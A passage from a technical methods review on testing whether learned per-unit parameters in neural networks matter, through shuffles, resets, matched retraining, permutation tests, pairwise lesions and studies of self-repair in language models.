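In the frequency example, resetting every neuron to the layer mean gives each one a preferred frequency of 7.1 Hz, the mean on the log scale. This moves the values by 1.13, compared with 1.60 for the shuffle. If the reset hurts performance much less than noise of the same size, the network doesn't need differences between its neurons' frequencies, and the shuffle probably did its damage by giving extreme values to the wrong neurons. If performance collapses, the network may need those differences, or it may only have adapted to each neuron's value.

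Dividing the frequency range into ten groups and shuffling within each one exchanges only similar values, moving them by just 0.16, a factor of 1.17. If a network tolerates this but not a full shuffle, it may need roughly the right frequency in each neuron, or the full shuffle may do more harm only because it moves the values further. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, shuffling within filters did much less harm when only weights of the same sign changed places, but this restriction also reduced the displacement from 0.092 to 0.049.

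Shuffling only the learned shifts, while each neuron keeps its own starting value, resembles the method of Borgonovo and colleagues, with the starting value in the role of the prediction and the shift in the role of the prediction error. They found that adding shuffled errors directly could produce values outside the range of the data, which they prevented by transforming the features first. Frequencies can have the same problem. A neuron that starts at 1 Hz and receives a shift of −2 Hz would end up at −1 Hz, which is impossible, so the shifts should be ratios. This control also can't detect anything that all units learned in common. If training lowered every frequency by 20%, shuffling those shifts would change nothing, but a reset could still be harmful.

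The useful measure is the drop in performance in the network with learned values minus the drop in a network with fixed values that were never trained, at the same displacement. Queant and colleagues did not match the displacement in their shuffles, but they made a similar comparison in another experiment, on how well networks recognise human activities from corrupted sensor data. They trained networks from five initial spreads of delays and compared learned and fixed delays at the same final spread, interpolating between networks where necessary. Researchers could compare shuffles in the same way.

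**Other parameters.** Liao and colleagues matched their random sets only by number, and even that can be misleading for per-neuron parameters. A layer of 256 neurons with 256 inputs each has 65,536 weights, so changing 256 random weights alters about one input per neuron, while shuffling 256 frequencies alters the dynamics of almost every neuron. Thresholds or biases make a better comparison because each neuron has one. Changes in thresholds and frequencies are not directly comparable, so it makes sense to express each as a share of that parameter's standard deviation, or to adjust both until they alter the layer's output by the same amount.

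Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each unit's signal and divides by a stored standard deviation. Suppose those are 2 and 1, and a shuffle raises the actual mean to 5. The normalised signal now averages 3 instead of 0, which shifts the input to the whole next layer. To correct this, a researcher can keep every trainable parameter fixed, run training examples through the altered network and record new means and standard deviations. If most of the accuracy returns, the shuffle mainly disturbed the level of the signals. Because this correction mildly adapts the network, a report should give the accuracy both before and after it.

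Neither Choi and Chung nor Queant and colleagues used normalisation layers, so their networks have no stored statistics to update. An equivalent for spiking networks would be to adjust each neuron's threshold until the neuron spikes as often as it did before the shuffle. That would show how much of the drop comes from neurons that have become too active or too quiet.

### Measuring a curve instead of a point

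None of these comparisons is informative once performance has fallen to chance, as it nearly did in Choi and Chung's shuffled networks. The remedy is to increase each change in steps and plot the score against the distance moved, with one curve per comparison. The curves show how far the parameters can move before the network loses, say, half of its accuracy above chance. It helps to rescale the score as

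(score after the change − chance) / (intact score − chance)

so that networks with different intact accuracies all start at 1 and fall to about 0.

Queant and colleagues published curves of this kind for their delay shuffles. If the units are chosen at random, permuting a fraction q of them moves the values by √q times the distance of a full shuffle. Permuting a quarter of the frequencies in the worked example would move them by 0.80 instead of 1.60. But that distance is an average over the layer. The partial shuffle gives a quarter of the neurons badly wrong values and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas noise of the same overall size makes every neuron's value somewhat wrong. Shuffling within groups of increasing width resembles noise more closely because it spreads the change over the whole layer.

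### Counting networks, not shuffles

Researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about networks trained in a certain way, so the number that matters most is how many networks they trained. With N networks and m shuffles of each,

variance of the average drop = (variance between networks) / N + (variance between shuffles) / (N · m)

Suppose the drop has a standard deviation of 6 points between networks and 3 points between shuffles of the same network. Five networks with three shuffles each give a standard error of 2.8 points. Treating the 15 measurements as independent would understate it at about 1.7. Increasing the shuffles to 100 per network only reduces the standard error to 2.7, but training ten networks, still with three shuffles each, reduces it to 2.0.

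The calculation should also use paired differences, subtracting within each network before averaging. Pairing may matter little for a single control. In Choi and Chung's narrowest networks, intact accuracy varied by only 0.12 points, so nearly all the variation in the drop came from the scores after the reset.

Pairing matters more when comparing two controls, because a fragile network is likely to lose accuracy under both. For example, shuffling might lower the accuracy of three networks by 20, 35 and 50 points, while matched noise lowers it by 15, 29 and 46. The drops vary widely, but shuffling consistently does more damage than noise, by 5, 6 and 4 points. Even so, if shuffling and noise were equally harmful, shuffling would do more damage in all three networks one time in eight by chance. With five networks, the probability falls to 1 in 32, or about 0.03.

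### What a permutation p-value tests

A researcher with a single network can still compare its intact score with the scores after many shuffles. If b out of m shuffled versions score at least as well as the intact network, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the learned assignment were no different from a random one, the intact score would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all m + 1 scores, one from the intact network and m from the shuffles. With 19 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 shuffles.

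Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that the more obvious formula, b/m, is wrong because it estimates the p-value but ignores the uncertainty of the estimate. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher using b/m would reject a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The formula can also give a p-value of exactly 0, which would remain significant after correcting for any number of tests. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12 to call a layer's effect significant, which takes at least 239 shuffles of that layer.

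*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact. The null hypothesis must hold, the shuffles must all give different arrangements, and none may reproduce the original. Random shuffles can easily break the last two conditions in small layers or when delays are rounded to whole steps. Phipson and Smyth show that if the researcher draws shuffles independently and allows repeats, the exact p-value is slightly lower than the one the formula gives, so the formula is conservative.

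The larger problem is the null hypothesis, which is that a trained network's units are interchangeable, so that any of them could hold any of the values. Nobody should expect this to be true when the weights and values trained together. It is false even for Queant and colleagues' fixed delays, because the weights had adapted to them. In the genetic studies that Phipson and Smyth discuss, by contrast, researchers shuffle labels that divide samples into groups, and it is quite possible that the groups do not differ.

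Rejecting the null hypothesis shows little more than that training fitted the weights to the neurons' parameter values. The p-value also doesn't show how much it matters which neuron has which value. If the intact network beats all 99 shuffled versions, p is 0.01 whether shuffling lowers the score by an average of 0.1 points or 70.

The p-value is more useful when the units might be interchangeable, for example because the layer's learned values may not affect later layers, or because the learned shifts may be little more than noise around the starting values. Otherwise, a better null hypothesis is that the shuffle does no more damage than a comparison change of the same size. Testing this requires one paired difference from each of several networks.

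## Training again without the learned parameters

The controls described so far all alter a finished network. Matched retraining starts again from the beginning. Researchers train the full network and a restricted version of it, such as one whose time constants stay fixed, under the same conditions. The quantity of interest is

gap = average of [S(full network) − S(restricted network)]

where S is the score on new examples, and the average runs over pairs of training runs that share their data and random seed. The ResNets with frozen blocks and the FiTS networks with fixed frequencies were both restricted networks of this kind, whose other weights could adapt to the restriction from the first step.

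If training always found the best weights, the gap could never exceed the drop. Suppose a control replaces the learned values p with p′, and the restricted network keeps p′ throughout its training. This network could still learn the original weights w, which would score S(p′, w), so the best weights would score at least that much. Any part of the drop beyond the gap would then be due to the mismatch between the old weights and the new values, as in the calculation for the FiTS networks. Real training may not find the best weights, and in one of the results below the gap is larger than the drop.

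Conditions are matched if the restricted network gets the same data, amount of training and care in tuning as the unrestricted one. Liu tuned the learning rate separately for each design, because a rate that suits one may not suit another. Trying four rates for each of eight designs, on five datasets split ten ways each, took 1,600 training runs, whereas a frozen evaluation takes only a pass through the test examples.

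A comparison between different architectures is not matched in this sense. *HyVox* (Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiking network that recognises speakers and learns a time constant for each neuron's input. Its accuracy is 4.1 percentage points higher than that of a standard network for the same chip with the same number of connections. But it also has extra links from its fast layers to its slow ones, so the gain reflects the whole design and not the time constants alone.

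It also matters whether researchers shuffle before or after training. Pruning removes most of a network's weights to save computation, and some methods choose which weights to remove before training starts. Two research groups shuffled these choices within each layer and then trained the network, and its final accuracy stayed the same or even improved. Singh and Liu (2021) later examined this result in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* They found that the shuffle barely changed the distribution of the remaining weights in each layer, which they offer as a partial explanation. Because the remaining weights could adapt to the new arrangement during training, the result doesn't show that a pruned network would keep its accuracy if it were shuffled after training.

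### Learned matrices on the edges of a graph

Liu applied both frozen evaluation and matched retraining to one family of networks. The learned parts of these networks are matrices attached to the edges of a graph, not parameters of neurons, so the results are not direct evidence about gains or time constants. The same reasoning about drops and gaps applies.

A graph consists of nodes, such as the words of a text, and edges that link them. A graph neural network classifies each node using messages from its neighbours. In the sheaf neural networks that Liu studied, each edge has its own pair of matrices, which transform the messages passed between its two nodes. The network computes these matrices from the nodes' current states, using learned weights. Liu's networks had eight layers and 8-by-8 matrices.

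#### Changes that a fixed readout cannot detect

Liu proves two results about a simple case. The first concerns the score wᵀTx from the first section, which depends on the matrix T only through q = Tᵀw, where w holds the weights of the readout. Every matrix that produces a given q has the form

T = w·qᵀ / ‖w‖² + B, with Bᵀw = 0

The first term produces q, and the columns of B can be any vectors at right angles to w. For example, if w = (1, 0), the score depends only on the top row of T, so the bottom row can take any values without changing the output.

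These invisible directions make up 83% of all directions for 6-by-6 matrices, but when Liu started the matrices at the identity, which passes messages on unchanged, only 18% of the squared change from training lay in them. A more flexible readout leaves fewer invisible directions. With k hidden units in the readout, 6(6 − k) remain, so there are none at six hidden units.

#### Signal that a refitted readout recovers

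The second result concerns a node with several neighbours. All G neighbours send the same signal, positive for one class and negative for the other, but each in its own rotated coordinates. The ideal matrices undo the rotations, so the signals point the same way and add up. Without the matrices, the network averages signals that point in different directions.

Let m be the average of the neighbours' directions, each written as an arrow of length 1, and let m₁ be the part of m that points in the direction the original readout uses. If s is the strength of the signal, σ is the noise and c = s√G/σ, then the accuracies are

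- Φ(c) with the ideal matrices,
- Φ(c · m₁) without the matrices and with the old readout,
- Φ(c · ‖m‖) without the matrices and with a refitted readout,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since m₁ is never larger than ‖m‖, the loss with the old readout is at least as large as the loss after refitting.

Accuracy can be much lower with the old readout than with a refitted one. In Liu's simulation, G = 8, s = 2 and σ = 0.75, so c is about 7.5. If each neighbour's direction is 33.75 degrees further round than the last, ‖m‖ is 0.30 and m₁ is −0.14. The formulas then give an accuracy of 14% with the old readout, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and 99% with a refitted one. The simulation gave 14.9% and 98.8%. Nearly all the information was still there after the matrices were removed, but someone who tested only the frozen network would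 think the signal had been ruined.

If the eight directions are spread evenly around the circle, the arrows cancel and m is 0. Accuracy is then 50% with any readout, so a network on this task relies on its matrices and also needs them.

When there is only one message, a new readout with weights q = Tᵀw can always replace the matrix T. With several neighbours, a single linear readout can reproduce every score only if all the matrices give the same q. Whether other weights can replace a parameter therefore depends on how many different functions the parameter serves at once.

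### Fifty networks on five datasets

Liu trained 50 full networks, one on each of ten splits of five datasets. Replacing all the matrices with the identity lowered every network's score by at least 0.0975. Shuffling the matrices among the edges of each layer lowered every score by at least 0.0042. Liu then trained the restricted networks from scratch.

| Dataset | Identity: drop | Identity: gap | Shuffle: drop | One fixed shuffle: gap | New shuffle at every pass: gap |
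|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 0.323 | 0.070 | 0.260 | 0.125 | 0.068 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 0.237 | 0.047 | 0.126 | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| Questions | 0.122 | 0.042 | 0.025 | −0.004 | −0.003 |
| Tolokers | 0.194 | 0.006 | 0.094 | 0.002 | −0.003 |
| Minesweeper | 0.371 | −0.010 | 0.110 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

A negative gap means the restricted network did better. The score is accuracy for the first two datasets and AUROC for the others. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

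The largest drop in the table is on Minesweeper, where the network has to find the mines in a grid of squares. Replacing the learned matrices with the identity lowers the AUROC by 0.371, which leaves the network not far above guessing. Yet networks trained with identity matrices reached 0.945, compared with 0.935 for the full networks. Networks with a single learned pair of matrices per layer reached 0.948 and used 1,024 matrix parameters instead of 132,096.

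In the Roman-Empire dataset, the nodes are words from an encyclopedia article, and the network predicts each word's grammatical role. The full network was 84.5% accurate, higher than all seven restricted designs. The closest, at 81.6%, used diagonal matrices, which can scale the parts of a message but not mix them. The difference was 2.87 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.60 after allowing for the seven comparisons.

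Liu also looked at why the matrices might help there. The roles of the two linked words, taken in order, accounted for about half of the variation among the matrices in each layer. This is consistent with the network transforming messages differently for different grammatical relations, but it doesn't establish that this raises the accuracy.

The frozen tests did not predict the difference between the two datasets. The identity drop suggests that the matrices matter more on Minesweeper than on Roman-Empire, but retraining shows the reverse. The frozen tests on these two datasets used networks trained at a standard learning rate, while the retraining used the best rate for each design. This mismatch is unlikely to matter much compared with a drop of 0.371.

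### Shuffling throughout training

The last two columns of the table come from networks trained with shuffled matrices. For the fixed shuffle, Liu drew one permutation per layer before training and kept it through training and testing, so each edge always received the matrices computed for some other edge. For the resampled shuffle, Liu drew a new permutation every time the network processed the graph and averaged the network's predictions over eight permutations at test time. Both networks have the same number of parameters as the full network.

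These designs help to separate the effect of having varied matrices from the effect of having the right matrix on each edge. On Amazon-Ratings, networks with one learned pair of matrices per layer scored 0.033 below the full network, but networks with constantly reshuffled matrices scored only 0.002 below it. Variety apparently helped on this dataset, while the assignment of matrices to edges hardly mattered once the network could adapt. The assignment mattered a great deal on Roman-Empire, where networks with a fixed shuffle reached 71.9% accuracy, below the 77.4% of networks with no learned matrices.

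Constant reshuffling makes training noisier, which might by itself explain the poor result on Roman-Empire. Liu tested this by averaging each update over eight permutations, which cut the variance of the updates to about an eighth. The full network still scored more than 5 points higher. Allowing twice as many passes through the data didn't eliminate the difference either.

Liu then took the networks trained under one fixed shuffle and tested them under a different one. Their scores fell by only 0.0006 to 0.0063, compared with 0.025 to 0.260 for the full networks. This is probably because the same weights process every edge, and the graphs have between 66,000 and a million edges, counting both directions, so the weights cannot adapt to thousands of arbitrary pairings. A matrix from a random edge is effectively a random draw from a pool, and a different shuffle draws again from the same pool.

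This result should not carry over to per-unit parameters, because each neuron has its own incoming and outgoing weights, and training can fit those weights to whatever value the neuron has. This is why shuffling did so much damage to Queant and colleagues' networks with fixed random delays.

On Roman-Empire, the networks trained with the fixed shuffle lost only 0.0006 when Liu reshuffled their matrices, but they were already 12.5 percentage points behind the full network. Having the right matrix on each edge helps on this task, but these networks never had the chance to learn to use it, so their small drop doesn't show that the right matrices are unimportant.

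### Moving time constants and refitting the readout

Abulikemu and colleagues studied per-unit parameters while varying how much of the rest of the network could adapt. The signal-recovery task from the first section mixed two signals, one of which changed 16 times as fast as the other. In this task, separate time constants helped much less once units were connected, and the scores of networks with one shared time constant help explain why.

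| Connections among units | Score with one shared time constant | Benefit of separate time constants | Spread of effective timescales with one shared time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.257 | 0.046 |
| Fixed | 0.934 | 0.029 | 0.296 |
| Trained | 0.994 | 0.002 | 1.076 |

All these networks learned their time constants, whether shared or separate, so the benefit is a gap measured by matched retraining. A unit's effective timescale is how long its activity stays similar to itself when the network receives random input. Abulikemu and colleagues measured the spread of these timescales, as the standard deviation of their logarithms, in networks trained on a second task, recalling inputs after a delay. Effective timescales typically differed from the average by about 5% with no connections and by a factor of 2.9 with trained connections, even though every unit had the same time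 constant. The trained connections had produced the variety that separate time constants would otherwise provide.

The benefit also depends on the task. Without connections, separate time constants raised the score by only 0.013 when the two signals changed at the same speed.

#### Placement still matters

Moving the same time constants among the units of a randomly connected network changes its activity. To test whether it also changes performance, Abulikemu and colleagues kept the connections of 128-unit networks fixed and fitted a new linear readout for each placement of the time constants, which is a shuffle followed by partial retraining. The connections had never been trained with any placement and the readout was new each time, so a difference in performance could not come from weights fitted to an earlier placement.

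The researchers used the network's connections to decide where to place the time constants. Activity in a recurrent network is a mixture of patterns, or modes, that fade at different rates, and some units take part in the slow modes more than others. The researchers measured each unit's involvement in the slow modes with all time constants set equal, so the measure did not depend on the placements to be tested. They then gave the longest time constants either to the units most involved in the slow modes or to the units least involved.

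The first placement was better in four memory and decision tasks and with three kinds of wiring when the network had to hold information for 2.4 seconds. In a task that required weighing noisy evidence and reporting the decision 1.6 seconds later, the error rates of the two placements differed by 8.3 percentage points. Placing the time constants by a standard measure of how central each unit is in the network made a difference of only 3.2 points. These figures compare opposite extremes. A random shuffle would usually fall between them, so its effect should be smaller.

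Slowing the whole network does not fully explain why the better placement helped. Abulikemu and colleagues compared placements with nearly the same average effective timescale but different spreads, and the wider spread lowered the error by 7.5 points at the same delay. They also disturbed either the slow modes or the fast modes during the delay, removing similar amounts of activity. Disturbing the slow modes removed more of the advantage of good placement.

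#### Training compensates in part

In another experiment, 24 networks learned to remember a direction, starting from a moderately good or bad placement. The time constants stayed fixed. When the connections were trainable, networks with the good placement learned faster at first, and this advantage was larger for longer delays.

By the end of training at the 2.4-second delay, the networks could partly make up for a bad placement. The difference in error between the placements was on average 0.090 smaller with trainable connections than with frozen ones, and it was smaller in 20 of the 24 networks. In 23 of the 24 networks that started from a bad placement, the slow modes had also shifted towards the units with long time constants. The time constants could not move, so the connections must have adapted to them. Researchers usually infer co-adaptation in trained networks from a drop in performance,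 but here they could observe it in the connections.

When the time constants were trainable, training did not arrange them in the good placement. Their final correlation with involvement in the slow modes was close to zero (−0.02 with frozen connections and −0.03 with trainable ones). So an arrangement can help a network even if training doesn't find it, and the lack of a pattern in the learned values is not evidence that placement is unimportant.

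### Trained and fixed values in spiking networks

Studies of spiking networks often include a matched retraining, called an "ablation". The same word can also refer to changing a trained network without retraining it, so readers have to check whether the network was retrained after the change.

*SiLIF* (2025) studies spiking neurons with dynamics borrowed from another class of sequence models. Each neuron has a step size that sets how fast its state changes. Giving all neurons the same step size lowered performance by more than 6%. *SiLIF* searches for good training settings separately for each restricted version of the model, which makes the comparison fairer than reusing the full model's settings. The result is good evidence that varied step sizes help, but it does not show that a network has to learn them, since a fixed spread of values might have worked as well.

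Learning a time constant can also make a network worse. In *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks*, Kook, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a spiking ResNet to classify small photographs into 100 categories. All neurons in a layer shared one time constant and one threshold. The fixed or starting values were 2.0 time steps for the time constant and 1.0 for the threshold.

| Time constant | Threshold | Accuracy (%) |
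|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 75.56 |
| Trained | Fixed | 74.61 |
| Fixed | Trained | 76.98 |
| Trained | Trained | 77.22 |

Training the time constants lowered accuracy by 0.95 points when the thresholds were fixed and raised it by 0.24 points when the thresholds were trained too. The effect of training the time constants therefore depends on what else the network can learn. When the thresholds were fixed, either training moved the time constants in an unhelpful direction or they fitted the training images too closely. The loss cannot mean that the task favours fixed time constants as such, since training could have left them at 2.0.

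In another of the paper's experiments, every threshold was fixed at 0.5 instead of 1.0, with nothing else changed. Accuracy was 76.82%, only 0.16 points below the network with trained thresholds. The paper's complete method had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs on this dataset with the same number of time steps. Most of the apparent benefit of training the thresholds therefore came from moving them away from a poor starting value, which a short search could also have done. Similarly, Huebotter and colleagues found that learned time constants helped their robot controllers mainly when the initial ones were too long. A restricted network should therefore use the best fixed value the researcher can find, not just the full network's starting value.

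### Gains moved to another fly's wiring

A reset or shuffle keeps a network's weights and changes its per-unit parameters. Yad and Nabila (2026) did nearly the opposite in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, training gains on one wiring diagram and then testing them on another.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. Yad and Nabila took the fruit fly's compass, a circuit of slightly more than 400 neurons that keeps track of the direction the fly is facing, from the connectomes of four flies. In their model, the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

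W(i, j) = s(i) · e^γ(i) · κ · C(i, j)

where C is the number of synapses in the connectome, s is +1 or −1 for excitation or inhibition, and κ is a common scale. Training can change only γ, so e^γ is a learned gain. Some networks had one gain per neuron and others had one per cell type. Training also set the neurons' biases, the weights on the initial cue and the readout.

The task was to hold a direction for 40 time steps after a cue. Of 40 networks, 36 learned it, with errors between 0.3 and 1.6 degrees. Yad and Nabila then matched each neuron to its counterpart in another fly and transferred the gains and the other trained parameters to that fly's wiring. The median error for each pair of flies was between 82 and 92 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for guessing.

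By contrast, networks trained on the second fly's wiring from the start solved the task almost perfectly, so each of the four wiring diagrams supports the computation. The failure came from combining one fly's wiring with parameters fitted to another's.

Poor matching of the neurons does not seem to be the cause. Where anatomical labels were available, the matching was correct for all neurons in the circuit's main cell types and for 83% of those in one other type. A network also kept its performance when its parameters were passed through the same matching procedure and back onto its own wiring.

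The networks were so fragile that almost any change would have broken them. Increasing or decreasing all the weights by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Holding a direction without further input requires very finely tuned weights, because activity must neither fade nor drift. Networks even failed on a second version of the same fly's connectome that included some weak connections missing from the first, with errors of 13 to 74 degrees. The failed transfers therefore mainly show how precisely the gains and the wiring had to fit, and are poor evidence that the gains captured something particular to an individual fly.

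#### Refitting thirty numbers

Yad and Nabila also tried an intermediate amount of retraining. They trained a second group of networks with added noise, which made the networks more robust but less precise. After each transfer, they adjusted only one gain per cell type, about 30 numbers in all.

| Difference between the two wirings | Median error, frozen (degrees) | Median error, refitted (degrees) |
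|---|---|---|
| Same fly, weak connections filtered differently | 45 | 8 |
| Same fly, synapses detected by different software | 83 | 61 |
| Different fly | 88 | 57 |

Thirty adjustments corrected the smallest differences but not the larger ones. The result therefore depends on how much of the network the researcher allows to adapt, with frozen evaluation at one end of the scale and full retraining at the other. Training all the gains and the readout from scratch makes the other fly's wiring work, so an error of 57 degrees after refitting does not mean that gains cannot make it work.

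### What the gap depends on

The size of a gap depends on the task, the training method and the set of alternatives. Liu's results on the Questions dataset show how much the training method can matter. Replacing all the matrices in each layer of the finished networks with their average lowered the AUROC by 0.019, from 0.772 to 0.753. Networks trained from scratch with one learned pair of matrices per layer reached only 0.729, a gap of 0.043. Since an averaged network also has just one pair per layer, perfect training would have produced a score at least as high as 0.753, and the gap would have been no larger than the drop. Perhaps varied matrices help a network to learn good weights for its other parts, after which it no longer needs most of the variety. If so, the restricted network's score would understate how well a network with one pair per layer can perform.

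The ranking of designs also reversed when Liu repeated part of the comparison on Roman-Empire with an older type of sheaf network, using its standard learning rate. The full version averaged 69.5% accuracy, and a version with identity matrices and extra weights at each node averaged 80.4%. One collapsed training run lowered the full version's average, but the identity version was more accurate on all ten splits. Both the architecture and the tuning had changed, so either could explain the reversal.

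Liu does not call the reshuffled networks equivalent to the full ones, even where the average difference is below 0.003, because that would require deciding beforehand how small a difference counts as none.

A gap in scores also doesn't explain how the original network works, because the retrained network may reach the same score in a different way. On Minesweeper, networks trained without learned matrices find the mines slightly better than the full networks do, but the full networks perform far worse without theirs. Similarly, retraining the two-gain network with fixed gains doesn't change how much the original trained network depends on its learned gains.

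Yad and Nabila observed two such routes in a pilot experiment. They trained some networks with one fly's real wiring and others with 70% of those connections moved. After 40 steps, the networks with real wiring were off by about 1 degree and the shuffled ones by 1 to 5 degrees. When the researchers plotted the activity for all directions, it formed a round ring in the networks with real wiring. The shuffled networks stored the direction on a distorted loop that failed the researchers' test for a ring.

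## Why a harmless reset does not prove that a parameter is idle

Matched retraining can show that a network would have worked without a learned parameter, but a harmless reset does not show that the finished network makes no use of it. A reset tests only one change to the values, with one score, on one set of inputs. A learned value can affect every output of the intact network, yet resetting it may not lower the score.

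### Two units with the same signal

Suppose a network has to report whether a recording contains a tone, and half of the recordings do. Two units detect the tone. Each sends a signal equal to its gain when the tone is present, and 0 otherwise. The network answers "yes" if the two signals add up to more than 0.8. Training raised both gains from 0.2 to 1.

| Gains | Sum when there is a tone | Accuracy | Drop (points) |
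|---|---|---|---|
| As trained (1, 1) | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |
| First reset (0.2, 1) | 1.2 | 100% | 0 |
| Second reset (1, 0.2) | 1.2 | 100% | 0 |
| Both reset (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 50% | 50 |

Resetting either gain is harmless, but resetting both reduces the network to guessing, much as harmless resets of single layers did not add up in the digit networks. A pairwise test measures this:

interaction = drop(both) − drop(first) − drop(second)

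Here the interaction is 50 points. A positive value means that each unit can compensate for the other. In the two-gain network the interaction is 0, because resetting the gains separately raises the error by 0.25 and 1, and resetting them together raises it by the sum, 1.25. A negative value means that the two kinds of damage overlap, or that one reset partly reverses the damage from the other.

A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and even testing them all may not be enough. If a third unit also detected the tone, resetting any two of the gains would still be harmless.

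In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid testing every combination by removing a known group first. They studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, components that carry information between words, copy the name "Mary" to the output. Removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times the damage that the individual effects would suggest.

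To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each remaining head before and after removing the main group, then rank the heads by how much that effect increases. The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that measuring a unit's activity, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of removing it in the intact model cannot always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. The same procedure would work for time constants, but the researcher has to know which group to reset first.

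Testing a sample of pairs can also help. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built networks with known redundant pairs and trained a model to predict the effects of lesions (removing or otherwise disrupting a part). Lesioning pairs revealed the redundancy but did not reliably identify units that work only in combination. Testing 56 pairs instead of 4 cut the model's average error in predicting untested lesions from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

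### Lesioning every part of a small network

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned every neuron and every connection of a 19-neuron network that an evolutionary algorithm had designed to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Its weights stayed fixed throughout the lesion experiments.

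They first removed one element at a time. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections had almost no effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal.

Neuron 0 selects the action "do nothing". One of the network's inputs excites the neuron, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the inhibition, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player stops acting. Removing the whole neuron also removes the excitation, so the network can still select other actions. Cutting the exciting input alone was harmless, and cutting it together with the self-connection restored the score.

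Fakhar and Hilgetag then lesioned many combinations of elements and calculated each element's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. To do this, they removed the elements in a random order, recorded how much the score changed when they removed a given element, and averaged that change over 1,000 random orders. In the tone network, resetting a gain does not lower the score if it is reset first, but lowers it by 50 points if it is reset second. Each gain therefore has a Shapley value of 25, even though resetting it alone does not change the score.

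Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, even though the intact network plays as well without it. The single-lesion result is correct, but the Shapley value also counts the neuron's effect in networks that have already lost other parts. A second measure from the single lesions, the change in correlations among the neurons' activity, agreed with the single-lesion scores but not with the Shapley values. Agreement between two measures is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is idle if both come from changing one element at a time.

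The tiny network shows that a larger intervention can be harmless when a smaller one is not. A single network can't show how common such cases are, and silencing a neuron is more drastic than resetting its time constant. Still, resetting all of a unit's parameters together could be harmless even when its threshold matters, so it is worth also resetting each kind separately.

### Later layers that compensate

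Backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for a change during the same forward pass. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* by replacing the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model with that layer's output for a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer, and late layers that normally reduce the top answer's score reduced it less. For changes to the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so practice at coping with missing units does not explain the effect.

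Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after changes to single attention heads in several families of models. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

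Part of the network can compensate for a removed unit without any inactive unit becoming active. Suppose an early unit adds x to a score, and a later unit responds to it by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

Normalisation can also compensate for a removed or reset part. Many language models divide their signals by the signals' overall size just before the output. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, which amplifies everything that remains. If the correct word's score is 10 and the amplification is 2%, removing a contribution of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. If a layer's outputs go straight into this kind of normalisation, halving all of the layer's gains has no effect, because the normalisation compensates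 completely. Batch normalisation doesn't compensate this way in frozen evaluation, because it divides by stored values.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is proportional to the change. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two units in each model that carried about half of the verdict. They then moved the activity of these units in steps from its normal value towards its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contribution of a later unit to the verdict was approximately

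contribution = c + γ · λ

where λ is 1 in the intact model and −1 after a full swap, and c and γ are constants for that unit. Of the 81 later units and similar components they tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from 0, and 52 of those worked against the main units. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the responses at values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

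If compensation works this way, making a reset smaller does not avoid it, because a later unit that cancels 70% of a large change also cancels 70% of a small one. Ahmad and colleagues propose this as the single explanation of self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely to exist. The general claim is still open, because most of the new evidence comes from one true-or-false task, with components chosen because their effects on the vocabulary were easy to read.

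A researcher can stop later units from compensating by recording their outputs in the intact network and holding them at those values after the reset. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backup heads this way after removing the main three, the correct name's lead shrank by a further 0.57. A drop that appears only when later units are frozen shows that the parameter affects the computation, but the working network may perform just as well without the learned value because its later units are free to respond.

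### Values that barely moved

A reset can also be harmless because training left the parameter close to its starting value. Near the end of training, small changes in either direction hardly affect the error, and the damage grows roughly with the square of the change. For the four units with spread-out starting time constants, a reset moved the values a twelfth as far as a shuffle did. If this relationship held over the whole range, the reset would do 1/144 of the damage, so a network that lost 30 points after the shuffle would lose about 0.2 after the reset.

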